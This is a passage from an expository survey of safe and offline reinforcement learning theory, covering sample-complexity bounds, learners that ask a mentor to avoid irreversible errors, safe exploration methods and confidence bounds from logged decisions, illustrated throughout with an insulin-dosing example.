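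*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a milder version of C, which replaces d* with 1/S wherever d* is larger than 1/S, where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states and C = 10, an action that the best policy takes 20% of the time needs to make up only 0.01% of the log, instead of 2%. The paper's theorem holds with either version of C.

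### How many transitions are enough

The algorithm that Li and colleagues analyse starts by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. These counts give an estimated model of the environment. The algorithm then updates its scores repeatedly by the rule

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ · (average of V over the estimated next states) − b(s, a), 0 },

where r is the reward, V is the highest score available in a state and b is the penalty. The penalty shrinks as the number of records of that state and action grows. An action that never appears in a state takes the full penalty, 1/(1−γ), which is the largest return possible when each reward lies between 0 and 1. Its score is therefore zero.

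The theorem gives a sufficient size for the log. For the final policy to have regret of at most ε with high probability, the number of transitions must be of order

S · C / ((1−γ)³ε²),

times a constant and a logarithm. Take S = 1,000, C = 10 and γ = 0.99. The maximum return is 100, so a regret of 1% means ε = 1, and the formula gives 1,000 × 10 / 0.01³, or 10 billion transitions. An insulin pump that acts every three minutes produces about 175,000 transitions a year, so this would take some 57,000 patient-years. Cutting the regret to 0.1% would require a hundred times as much data. Earlier analyses of the same kind of algorithm had (1−γ)⁵ in the denominator, which would have raised the 10 billion to 100 trillion.

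Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the log is smaller than another constant times the same expression, for any learning method there is an environment where it misses the target with probability at least 1/8. No method can therefore improve on the rate in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Those constants matter a lot when applying the bounds to a real log. The proof uses a constant of about three million in the upper bound and 1/25,088 in the lower bound. The table applies both to the same example, with 95% confidence for the upper bound.

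| What the theorem establishes | Transitions | Patient-years of pump data |
|---|---|---|
| Any method can miss the target with this many or fewer | 400,000 | 2.3 |
| The rate without constants or logarithms | 10 billion | 57,000 |
| This many are enough | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion |

The two proven figures differ by a factor of about four trillion. This gap is hardly a fault in the work, since Li and colleagues describe both constants as conservative and were trying to establish the form of the dependence. But a hospital with 50,000 patient-years of records would fall between the two figures, so it could conclude nothing definite about its own case. The penalty is similarly conservative. With the constant used in the proof and a log of 10 billion transitions, an action needs roughly 9,000 records in a given state before its penalty drops below the full range of returns. A practitioner would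 presumably choose a smaller penalty, which the proof would not cover.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the reward function and that each transition is drawn independently, whereas each reading in a pump log depends on the one before. Li and colleagues handle this dependence in a second theorem for runs of fixed length H. It requires independence only between whole runs, and it needs on the order of H³SC/ε² of them. With H = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, this is 10 billion runs, or a trillion transitions, partly because the theorem allows the environment to behave differently at every step. Many runs from the same patient would still violate the assumption that runs are independent.

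### When there are too many states to count

A thousand states is very few. Emerson and colleagues' insulin controller takes 11 inputs, and sorting each into ten bands would give 100 billion combinations. Practical methods therefore describe states and actions by a limited number of features and assume that situations with similar features have similar values, rather than learning about each state separately. This raises the question of whether a log that covers all the features well is enough, even if it misses many individual states.

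Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that the data needed to evaluate a policy from a log can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even under generous assumptions. They assume that the value of every policy is an exactly linear function of d known features, and that the log covers the directions of the feature space as evenly as is mathematically possible. For a single decision, these assumptions would let ordinary regression estimate values accurately from a modest amount of data. For H decisions in sequence, any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of a given policy to within a constant error.

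The proof constructs an environment in which the error grows at each step. When d = 20, each of the H steps has ten ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state, which the log never covers. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary ones, scaled so that its value must be √10, about 3.2, times the value of taking one of the two actions in an ordinary state. That ordinary value equals the value of the special state at the next step. A tiny reward in the last ordinary states therefore grows by a factor of 3.2 with each step back from the end.

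With H = 10, the growth is a factor of 100,000. The policy starts in the special state, and its value is either 0 or 1. The only evidence in the log for which value is correct comes from the final rewards, which are +1 or −1. The probability of +1 is exactly 0.5 if the value is 0 and 0.500005 if it is 1. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of 10 billion samples with H = 10 and 10²⁰ with H = 20.

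The result also applies to choosing a policy. Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard environment. A learner that cannot tell whether the environment is worth 0 or 1 cannot reliably make the better choice, and the wrong one earns 0.5 less.

C is infinite because the log lacks exactly the states the policy visits, so failure is unsurprising by that measure. However, the features were meant to make up for missing states, and in a single-step problem they would. The example is a reason not to trust a learned policy in unfamiliar states just because its inputs resemble familiar ones. It is a worst case built for the purpose, so it does not show that real insulin or robot data behave this badly.

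Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that avoid the exponential growth. The first is that the policy stays close to the data at every step. Small mismatches still multiply, so a mismatch factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps raises their bound on the squared error nearly 14,000-fold. The second, completeness, requires that working back one step from any linear value function gives another linear one. Steier notes that practitioners can rarely verify completeness in advance.

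### What the log cannot supply

To use the sample-size theorem, an operator needs to know C. The operator can estimate dᵇ from the log, but d* depends on the best policy, which the learner is trying to find. Steier therefore says that C is impossible to compute exactly from data. The penalty bound also depends on the best policy. An operator can calculate the penalty for each state and action, but has to average it over the best policy's path, which is unknown. Using the learned policy's path instead would be misleading, because pessimism steers the learned policy towards well-recorded states, where penalties are small whether or not the best policy goes there.

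The theorem guarantees low regret if the log covers the best policy well enough, but the log alone can't establish that it does, so the rate doesn't certify that regret will be low. Fellows and colleagues instead bound regret in terms of the information that a Bayesian model of the environment still lacks.

If the penalties are valid, the learned policy's pessimistic score is a lower bound on its expected return, and an operator can calculate it without knowing the best policy. In the two-dose example, the clinic can state with 95% confidence that dose A's expected return is at least 0.636. This bound certifies dose A's performance but does not show how much better another dose might be.

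### Two gates before deployment

Steier proposes turning the theory into two checks that a policy must pass before deployment. The first asks whether the log covers the candidate policy. The operator runs the candidate in a model learned from the log and trains a classifier to tell the resulting states and actions from those in the log. The classifier's output gives each logged transition a weight w, which estimates how much more often the candidate would produce it than the behaviour policy did. The effective sample size is then

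(Σw)² / Σw².

If 100 of 10,000 transitions have weight 100 and the rest have weight zero, the effective sample size is 100.

The gate passes if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. Leverage measures how strongly the fitted value at a data point depends on that point. If any test fails, the gate returns a warning or abstains, and the operator should collect more data or only estimate the value of policies without deploying them.

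Steier calls these thresholds practical defaults and lists coverage estimates with finite-sample guarantees as an open problem. The procedure itself also has weaknesses. It predicts the candidate's path with a learned model, which is least reliable in the states where the log has little data. It also caps the weights at a level the user chooses, and if the cap is 30 or less, the test on their 99th percentile can't fail. More importantly for regret, the gate measures coverage of the candidate policy, whereas C concerns the best one. A candidate that copies the behaviour policy would pass easily, even if that policy was poor.

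The second gate requires a regret certificate, U, to fall below a chosen tolerance. Steier illustrates both gates with a robot-style grid of 100 squares and a log of 5,000 runs in which the behaviour policy moved at random. The candidate fails the first gate, with an effective sample size of 74. The operator then collects 200 more runs with the candidate, adding occasional random moves. The effective sample size rises to 312, the candidate passes the first gate, and the certificate is 0.12 of the maximum return, below the tolerance of 0.15.

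So the example that ends in approval is not offline, because it needs extra runs. On a grid, those runs harm no one. With an insulin pump, they would mean testing a policy on patients, with random doses added, just after the evidence for that policy had failed the gate. The value of 0.12 also looks like an illustration rather than a calculated bound. Steier's own worst-case rate for a grid of this size, with four actions and 30 moves per run, gives about 830,000 runs for that accuracy, although an easy grid might need far fewer.

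Steier defines U as a quantity computed from the data collected so far and credits Dann and colleagues with an efficient way to calculate it when the states are few enough to list. Their learner keeps acting, so it can try actions whose outcomes are still uncertain, which shrinks the certificate. The description of the gate includes no method for a fixed log.

In small problems, an operator can in principle bound regret from offline data alone. The operator computes an upper bound on the best achievable return by adding the margins instead of subtracting them, then subtracts the lower bound on the learned policy's return. For the two doses, the upper bound for B exceeds 1, so it is capped at 1, the highest possible return, and the certificate for A is 1 − 0.636 = 0.364. This bound is valid, but it exceeds a tolerance of 0.15, even though A is the better dose and its regret is zero.

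The certificate for A is loose because the clinic has only four records of dose B. The pessimism theorem's bound doesn't depend on B, since it requires good records only of the best action. But a clinic that doesn't know which action is best also needs enough records of the others to rule them out. If B's observed average equaled its true value of 0.50, the clinic would need about 27 records of B to bring the certificate below 0.15, so 23 more patients would have to receive the worse dose.

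## Theorems on learning after deployment, when some errors cannot be undone

The clinic could collect its missing records of dose B by deploying a controller that keeps learning while it treats patients. The controller would try dose B occasionally, get poorer results and settle on dose A. Most regret theory is about learners like this, but nearly all of it assumes that the learner can recover from anything it tries. Theorists who drop that assumption have had to replace it, usually with a person the learner can ask or a policy already known to be safe.

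### What a sublinear bound promises

A cumulative regret bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds K, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. Suppose a dosing controller treats one patient per round and its cumulative regret is at most 10√K. The average is then at most 1 after 100 patients, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. But the bound allows a regret of 1 for each of the first 100 patients. Regret tends to come early, because the controller has to try poor doses to discover that they are poor.

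*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that this accounting makes sense only if no single mistake does too much harm. The standard models ensure this by assuming that the learner's actions have no lasting effect, that it can always return to its earlier state, or that someone resets the system before each run.

A controller with a 0.999 chance of avoiding disaster each day loses only 0.001 a day on average compared with a perfect controller, but its chance of lasting 1,000 days is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This controller never improves, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to time. Sublinear regret is not enough to prevent disaster either. If a learner's risk of disaster on day t is 0.01/√t, its cumulative regret over T days grows only in proportion to √T, but its chance of avoiding disaster forever is still zero.

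| Days in use | Average daily risk so far | Chance of no disaster so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.2% |

Disaster can become almost certain even when the average daily risk goes to zero. A controller is likely to avoid disaster only if the sum of the daily risks stays small, which is a much stronger requirement than a falling average.

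### Traps

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. A learner that picks at random loses, on average, half the difference between the two rewards. More data can't help, because the learner can get information only by taking one of the actions, and neither can be undone.

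A trap is a state that the learner can enter but not leave. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argued that traps are a particular danger to agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that their performance approaches the best possible over time in every environment they might face. Such an agent has to keep exploring, because an action it has rarely tried might be the best one. If exploration can lead to a trap, the agent eventually enters it.

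Some definitions of success leave out the damage from past errors because they compare the agent with the best policy from its present state onward. In Hell, every action earns the same low reward, so an agent that has entered it counts as optimal from then on, as Plaut and colleagues note.

Kosoy showed in 2019 that a learner can avoid traps by delegating to a mentor. In Plaut and colleagues' summary of that result, the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance, however small, of taking the best one. The learner can approach the best achievable reward even if the mentor's own performance is mediocre. The proof requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The insulin controller described earlier had 100 billion states when each input was sorted into only ten bands.

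### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The 2024 model allows infinitely many possible inputs. At each step, the learner sees an input, such as a patient's recent readings, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff at each step is the probability of getting through it without catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and Plaut and colleagues define

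regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs).

Regret here is measured against the mentor, not the best policy. The learner never observes a payoff, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. As the number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks should go to zero.

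To use an answer more than once, the learner has to apply it to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization, which means that if the learner faces input x and copies the mentor's action at x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

Even so, the task is provably impossible in general. For any learner whose questions to the mentor become rare, there are environments where the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the learner almost never does.

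An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a learner has a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The range of inputs is divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each is chosen independently, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, which reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 77,000.

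The mentor's policy in this construction becomes arbitrarily complex as T grows. The positive result rules that out by requiring the policy to belong to a set that the learner knows and that has finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of choices the set's policies can reproduce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few values that an adversary picks.

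The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. At other times, it draws a candidate according to the weights. If the mentor has never chosen that candidate's proposed action for a sufficiently similar input, the algorithm asks the mentor before acting.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how much harm each one does. For n-dimensional inputs, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T. When n = 1, the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/3), and the share of steps on which the learner needs to ask a question shrinks roughly like T^(−1/6).

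### When an action changes everything after it

The 2024 model compares the mentor and the learner on the same sequence of inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In the 2025 extension, the learner's actions determine the next state, nobody resets the system, and the learner must also earn reward. Plaut and colleagues now compare a run by the mentor with a separate run by the learner from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1, almost the maximum.

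Under similar conditions, the researchers prove that regret and the number of questions to the mentor both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average of each per time step goes to zero. Local generalization must now also apply to transitions, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states. They believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states when some errors are permanent.

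The proof requires the total added risk of catastrophe, not just its average, to go to zero. An irreversible mistake can lose up to one unit of reward at every remaining step. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of making such a mistake near the start, however long it will run. Its expected loss is up to about 10 units over 1,000 steps and 10,000 units over a million, so the average loss stays at up to about 0.01 per step. The theorem bounds the regret by T + 1 times the total added risk, so the average regret goes to zero if that total does.

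The total risk goes to zero as T grows, even though risks only accumulate during a deployment, because T is the planned length of the deployment, not the time elapsed. A learner with a longer planned deployment starts with a stricter standard for what counts as familiar, and it asks more questions. In one dimension, it relies on an earlier answer only within a distance of 0.01 for a deployment of 10,000 steps, and 0.001 for a million.

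### What the mentor and the similarity assumption have to supply

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use and that its bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large. Emerson and colleagues' insulin controller has 11 inputs and makes about 175,000 decisions a year. Keeping only the dependence on T, the limit on questions is about 60% of a year's decisions, or 290 a day. The limit on the total added risk is about 7, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, and it keeps rising until about 26 billion steps, or 150,000 years. These are worst-case rates without their constants, so a real learner might do far better. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial offline dataset could improve the bounds considerably.

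The mentor's competence matters even more than the rate. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding disaster each day, a learner that matches the mentor perfectly still has only a 0.37 chance of lasting 1,000 days. The learner's regret against the best policy is the mentor's regret plus the gap between learner and mentor, and the theorems bound only that gap. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

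Choosing a mentor is difficult for insulin dosing. A specialist will not answer 290 questions a day, day and night. The algorithm already in the pump could answer them all, but then the theorem guarantees patients only roughly the care they have now. Kosoy's result looks more attractive here because it lets the learner surpass a safe but mediocre mentor, though it applies only to much simpler environments.

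The learner requests help only when a state looks unfamiliar, so local generalization has to hold in the other states, where nobody checks its actions. Plaut and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of X-rays, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description of the images would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need that description, but it does need to measure distances as if it had it. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

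Missing information, such as unrecorded exercise, is a harder problem here too. Two evenings with identical readings are at distance zero, so the learner will not ask the mentor even if the safe doses differ. The 2025 theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the learner observes the whole state. The theory also needs local generalization. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and the 2024 paper proves that this is impossible even for some simple sets of policies.

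### Staying within a limit in every round

Other methods use no mentor and instead limit the learner from the first round. The mildest limit concerns reward. A conservative learner, for example, might have to keep its total reward at 90% or more of what the baseline policy would have earned by then. If the baseline earns 0.7 a day and the learner matches it for 100 days, the learner has 70 points and needs only 63. The requirement rises by 0.63 a day, so the learner may then score zero for 11 days in a row without breaking the rule. An online shop might accept that, but 11 days of failed insulin dosing could kill a patient.

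Control theorists often use a physical limit instead. In a linear system, the next position is a fixed multiple of the present one, plus a fixed multiple of the control input, plus noise. The learner does not know the multiples but must, with high probability, keep the position inside a safe range throughout. For one-dimensional systems, Schiffer and Janson (2024) proved that regret of order √T over T steps is possible if the noise is spread widely enough, and of order T^(2/3) for a broader class of noise. Ignoring constant factors, these are 1,000 and 10,000 over a million steps. Wide noise helps because it moves the system, and the corrections that keep the position in range also reveal how the system responds to control.

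*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Krause and colleagues, 2017) extended safe learning to nonlinear systems. The learner starts in a small region where it can show that the system is stable, collects data there and enlarges the region as its model improves. The proof relies on a statistical assumption about how regular the dynamics are. In simulation, the learner improved its control of an inverted pendulum without letting it fall.

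Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that the 2017 method needs someone to reset the system manually at every time step. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy derived from offline data or a simulator. For each action the learner proposes, SOOPER adds the failure cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. The action goes ahead if the sum is below the cost budget; otherwise, the cautious policy acts. Ignoring discounting, with a budget of 25 and an accumulated cost of 12, SOOPER would allow an action with a predicted cost of 9 but not one of 14.

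The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty, much as pessimistic learners penalise reward estimates based on few records. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the cautious policy has to take over less often. The learner tries riskier behaviour in a learned model of the environment. A run in the model ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would then collect. The learner therefore gets more reward by finding ways to outperform the cautious policy without triggering it.

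Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected failure cost stays within the budget in every episode. The cumulative regret over N episodes, measured against the best policy within the budget, is at most of order Γ^(7/2)·√N. Γ reflects how much there is to learn about the dynamics and grows with N. If Γ grew as fast as N^(1/7), the bound would no longer be sublinear, so the bound is useful only for fairly regular systems.

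They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Across five repetitions, the car started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward while staying within the safety limit throughout training. This is good evidence that the method can work on hardware, but it doesn't certify that the car is safe. The proof assumes known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change and a correct measure of the model's uncertainty, whereas in the experiment they estimated that uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks.

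Even if a learner meets its safety limit in every episode, the risk can also accumulate across episodes. If an episode is a day and the budget allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal failure, a learner that never exceeds the budget may still have only a 0.37 chance of lasting 1,000 days. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a method that limits expected costs during learning so that it can also limit the probability of an event such as a collision. That probability is closer to what a regulator would want to know, but the limit still applies to each episode separately. Episodes also presuppose a reset, which is possible for a race car on a track but not for a patient. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

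### Where the safe starting policy comes from

A safe starting policy can come from a simulator. *SPiDR* (2025) aims to transfer a policy safely to the real system without data from that system. It builds on domain randomization, which means training across many simulated variations to prepare for the real one. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that randomization by itself provides no explicit safety guarantee. Its method adjusts how much risk the policy takes during deployment.

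In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) start with a baseline policy that already operates safely in the real system and ask when a candidate from a simulator may replace it. They aim for every policy in an unlimited sequence of updates to be safe with high probability, however inaccurate the simulator is. They report that results on three benchmarks support their theory.

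The risk of error grows with the number of updates certified, as well as with the number of days. If each update has an independent 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one of 20 updates does so is 64%. A standard remedy is to reduce the error allowed at update k in proportion to 1/k², for example from 3% at the first update to 0.03% at the tenth, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the tenth update would need only about 2.3 times as much data as the first.

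A controller that starts out safe may not learn to perform well. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of policies that stay safe on the original task while the controller learns a new one, but the region may contain no policy that performs well on either task. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) achieved a better result on a real cart that balances a pole. Its controller blended a learned policy with a safe one and relied less on the safe one as learning progressed.

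For an insulin pump, the algorithm already in use is probably the most credible safe starting policy, because years of records show how it performs. But SOOPER's theorem requires the cautious policy to incur no more failure cost than the best policy within the budget would, from every possible state. That includes states the old algorithm would never have reached by itself, such as one where the patient has far more active insulin than it would have given. The pump's records may contain no such case, and if the old algorithm takes over then, it can stop further doses but can't remove the insulin already in the body.

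## Confidence bounds computed from logged decisions

Analysts can use decisions logged under the old algorithm to estimate how well a particular new policy would perform, which is easier than finding the best policy. They reweight the logged runs to resemble runs under the new policy, then subtract a margin for sampling error from the average return. This gives a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return. It isn't a bound on regret, but a hospital can compare it with the return of current care before using the new policy on any patient.

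### Importance weighting

Suppose a clinic gave each patient a starting dose of A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. Of 1,000 patients, 800 received A, which worked for 560 of them, and 200 received B, which worked for 100. A proposed policy would give each dose half the time.

Importance weighting multiplies each logged outcome by

w = (new policy's probability of the logged action) / (old policy's probability of that action).

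Here w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The 560 successes with A count as 350, and the 100 successes with B count as 250. The estimated success rate is 600/1,000 = 0.60, the expected rate for an even mixture of a 70% treatment and a 50% treatment.

For a run of several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. The probability of a run also depends on how the patient's body responds to each dose, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels out. The method's main advantage is therefore that the analyst needs no model of the patient. The weighted returns, averaged over many possible logs, equal the new policy's true value as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

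### From an average to a lower bound

Any single log may give too high an average by chance. High-confidence off-policy evaluation replaces the average with a lower bound that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, built theirs on the empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and write X̄ for the average of the n weighted returns, s² for their sample variance and b for the largest value a weighted return could take. If the runs are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

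J(π̂) ≥ X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The term with s² covers ordinary scatter in the weighted returns and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term with b covers rare, very large values that may be missing from the log. It shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but b can be enormous. Raising the confidence level has a comparatively small effect, since reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% only raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 6.0.

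For the clinic, s² is about 0.48 and b is 2.5. At 95% confidence the two margins are 0.060 and 0.022, so the lower bound is about 0.52. With 100 patients in the same proportions, the bound would be 0.19.

Useful bounds are much harder to get for longer runs. Thomas and colleagues tested several bounds on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their log held 100,000 runs of 20 decisions each, with an average weighted return of 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The 95% lower bounds varied very widely between methods.

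| Method | Lower bound on a value between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality with capped returns | 0.154 |

The last method, Thomas and colleagues' own, replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c. Capping can only lower the expected average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value, and c replaces the huge b in the formula. The cap must not depend on the runs used for the bound, so they chose it with a twentieth of the data and computed the bound from the rest. The best cap here was about 100.

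*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) includes a different remedy for single decisions, adding a constant λ to the old policy's probability in each weight. With λ = 0.09, an action that the old policy took 1% of the time has a weight of at most 10 instead of 100. The accompanying bound subtracts another term to account for the distortion this causes.

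### Why long runs defeat the method

Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old policy takes that action half the time. A run of 20 decisions under the old policy then has a 1/2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the new policy at every step. A run that matches has a weight of about a million, and all other runs have a weight of zero.

A log of 100,000 such runs has about a 91% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero. If it contains one match with a return of 0.5, the estimate is about 5.2, even though no return can exceed 1. The method is still correct on average, but only over far more logs than anyone will collect. Capping keeps the lower bound valid but does not make up for the missing matches.

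Even if the old and new policies agree on 99% of an insulin pump's 480 daily decisions, they agree on every decision in only about one logged day in 125, or three days a year for each patient. They agree for a whole week in roughly one week out of 460 trillion. Importance weighting over full runs is therefore practical only for short sequences of decisions or for policies that hardly differ.

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the variance of these estimates grows exponentially with the length of the run. Analysts can avoid this by comparing how much time each policy spends in each state, instead of multiplying a ratio for every decision. They then have to estimate those times for the new policy, usually by assuming that logged transitions are independent or that each run is long enough to be typical. Wang and colleagues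 derive an interval that needs neither assumption, but it requires a finite number of states, all of which the old policy visits.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses no weights. The method finds all the value functions that are consistent with the log at a chosen confidence level, then reports the lowest and highest policy values among them. The true value function has to belong to the class the method searches. According to Wang and colleagues, the interval shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving its width takes 16 times as much data.

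### Bootstrap intervals

Guaranteed bounds are loose partly because they must hold for every distribution of weighted returns in the permitted range. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use approximations.

The bootstrap is a common way to compute a confidence bound. From a log of n runs, a computer draws n runs at random, allowing repeats, and estimates the new policy's value from them. It does this perhaps 2,000 times and sorts the estimates from lowest to highest. The estimate 5% of the way up the list is an approximate 95% lower bound on the policy's value.

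The bootstrap treats the log as if it were the whole population. If one run in 1,000 ends in disaster and the log contains no such run, no resample will contain one either. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* that the bootstrap has strong guarantees as the amount of data goes to infinity but none for a finite sample. Its error rate should be close to δ but may exceed it.

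*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared a guaranteed 95% lower bound with a refined bootstrap on artificial data that, like weighted returns, had occasional large values. Over 100,000 trials at each sample size, the guaranteed bound was never above the true value, although a 5% error rate was allowed. The bootstrap bound was too high about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the bootstrap wastes less data, but the test covered only one distribution, and the true value was known.

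Hanna and colleagues also combined the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment. They run the new policy in the model, so estimating its value doesn't require logged runs that match it. In two simulated tasks, this gave tighter bounds with less data, and the error rates were generally close to 5% or lower, though they could be higher with only two logged runs. When they used the wrong type of model in one task, the bound settled well below the true value. A bound above the true value would be dangerous, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. For settings that need a strict guarantee, they recommend the guaranteed bounds if there is enough data.

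In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) trained policies on mountain-car logs and tested at each round whether a bootstrap lower bound on the new policy's return exceeded the old policy's return. When they computed the bound from weighted runs, the test never detected an improvement, even though two of the three learning methods had produced better policies. When they used a learned model instead, the test detected an improvement by the fourth round for one of those methods. Each test used fresh runs, and the researchers could confirm the result only because they had a simulator.

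### Keeping the baseline unless the evidence is good enough

In safe policy improvement, the operator deploys the new policy only if the lower confidence bound on its value reaches a set minimum, usually the value of the baseline policy. Otherwise the baseline stays in use.

In the clinic example, the present mixture of doses succeeds 66% of the time. A new policy that gives dose A to 95% of patients would have a true success rate of 69%. With 1,000 records in the proportions above, the lower bound on the new policy's success rate is about 63%, so the clinic keeps the present policy. With 10,000 records, the bound rises to about 67% and the new policy passes. The rule therefore protects patients from a bad replacement, but it also delays a good one until the log is large enough.

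The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* puts a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to find one candidate policy that it predicts will perform well and pass the test. It then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance, and returns the candidate if the bound meets the required minimum or "No Solution Found" if it doesn't. With the guaranteed bound, the probability of returning a policy whose performance is below the minimum is at most δ.

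A fixed minimum does not account for uncertainty about the baseline's performance. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents an algorithm, SEA, that does so for one-step decisions such as ranking search results. SEA replaces the current policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's performance is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, a worse policy passes this test with probability at most 2δ.

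### Decision-Point RL

A log may contain a lot of evidence about a few decisions and almost none about the rest. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents DPRL, an algorithm that changes only the well-documented decisions.

1. Count how often each action appears in each state, and average the returns that followed it in the log.
2. Keep an action if it appears at least N times and its average return is at least as high as the state's overall average.
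3. Mark each state that has at least one remaining action as a decision point. In all other states, defer to whoever or whatever makes the decision now.
4. Build a model that moves directly from one decision point to the next, with the rewards and elapsed time in between taken from the log.
5. Use the model to choose the best remaining action at each decision point.

DPRL can find improvements that a pessimistic learner would miss. Suppose 500 patients received the same treatment and then followed 500 different courses, most of them good. A learner that penalizes every rarely visited state would lower its estimate of the treatment's value, because each later state has only one record. DPRL would average all 500 outcomes.

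Write m for the number of state-action pairs that appear at least N times, and V_max for the largest possible value. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(DPRL's policy) − J(old policy) ≥ −(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √(ln(m/δ) / N).

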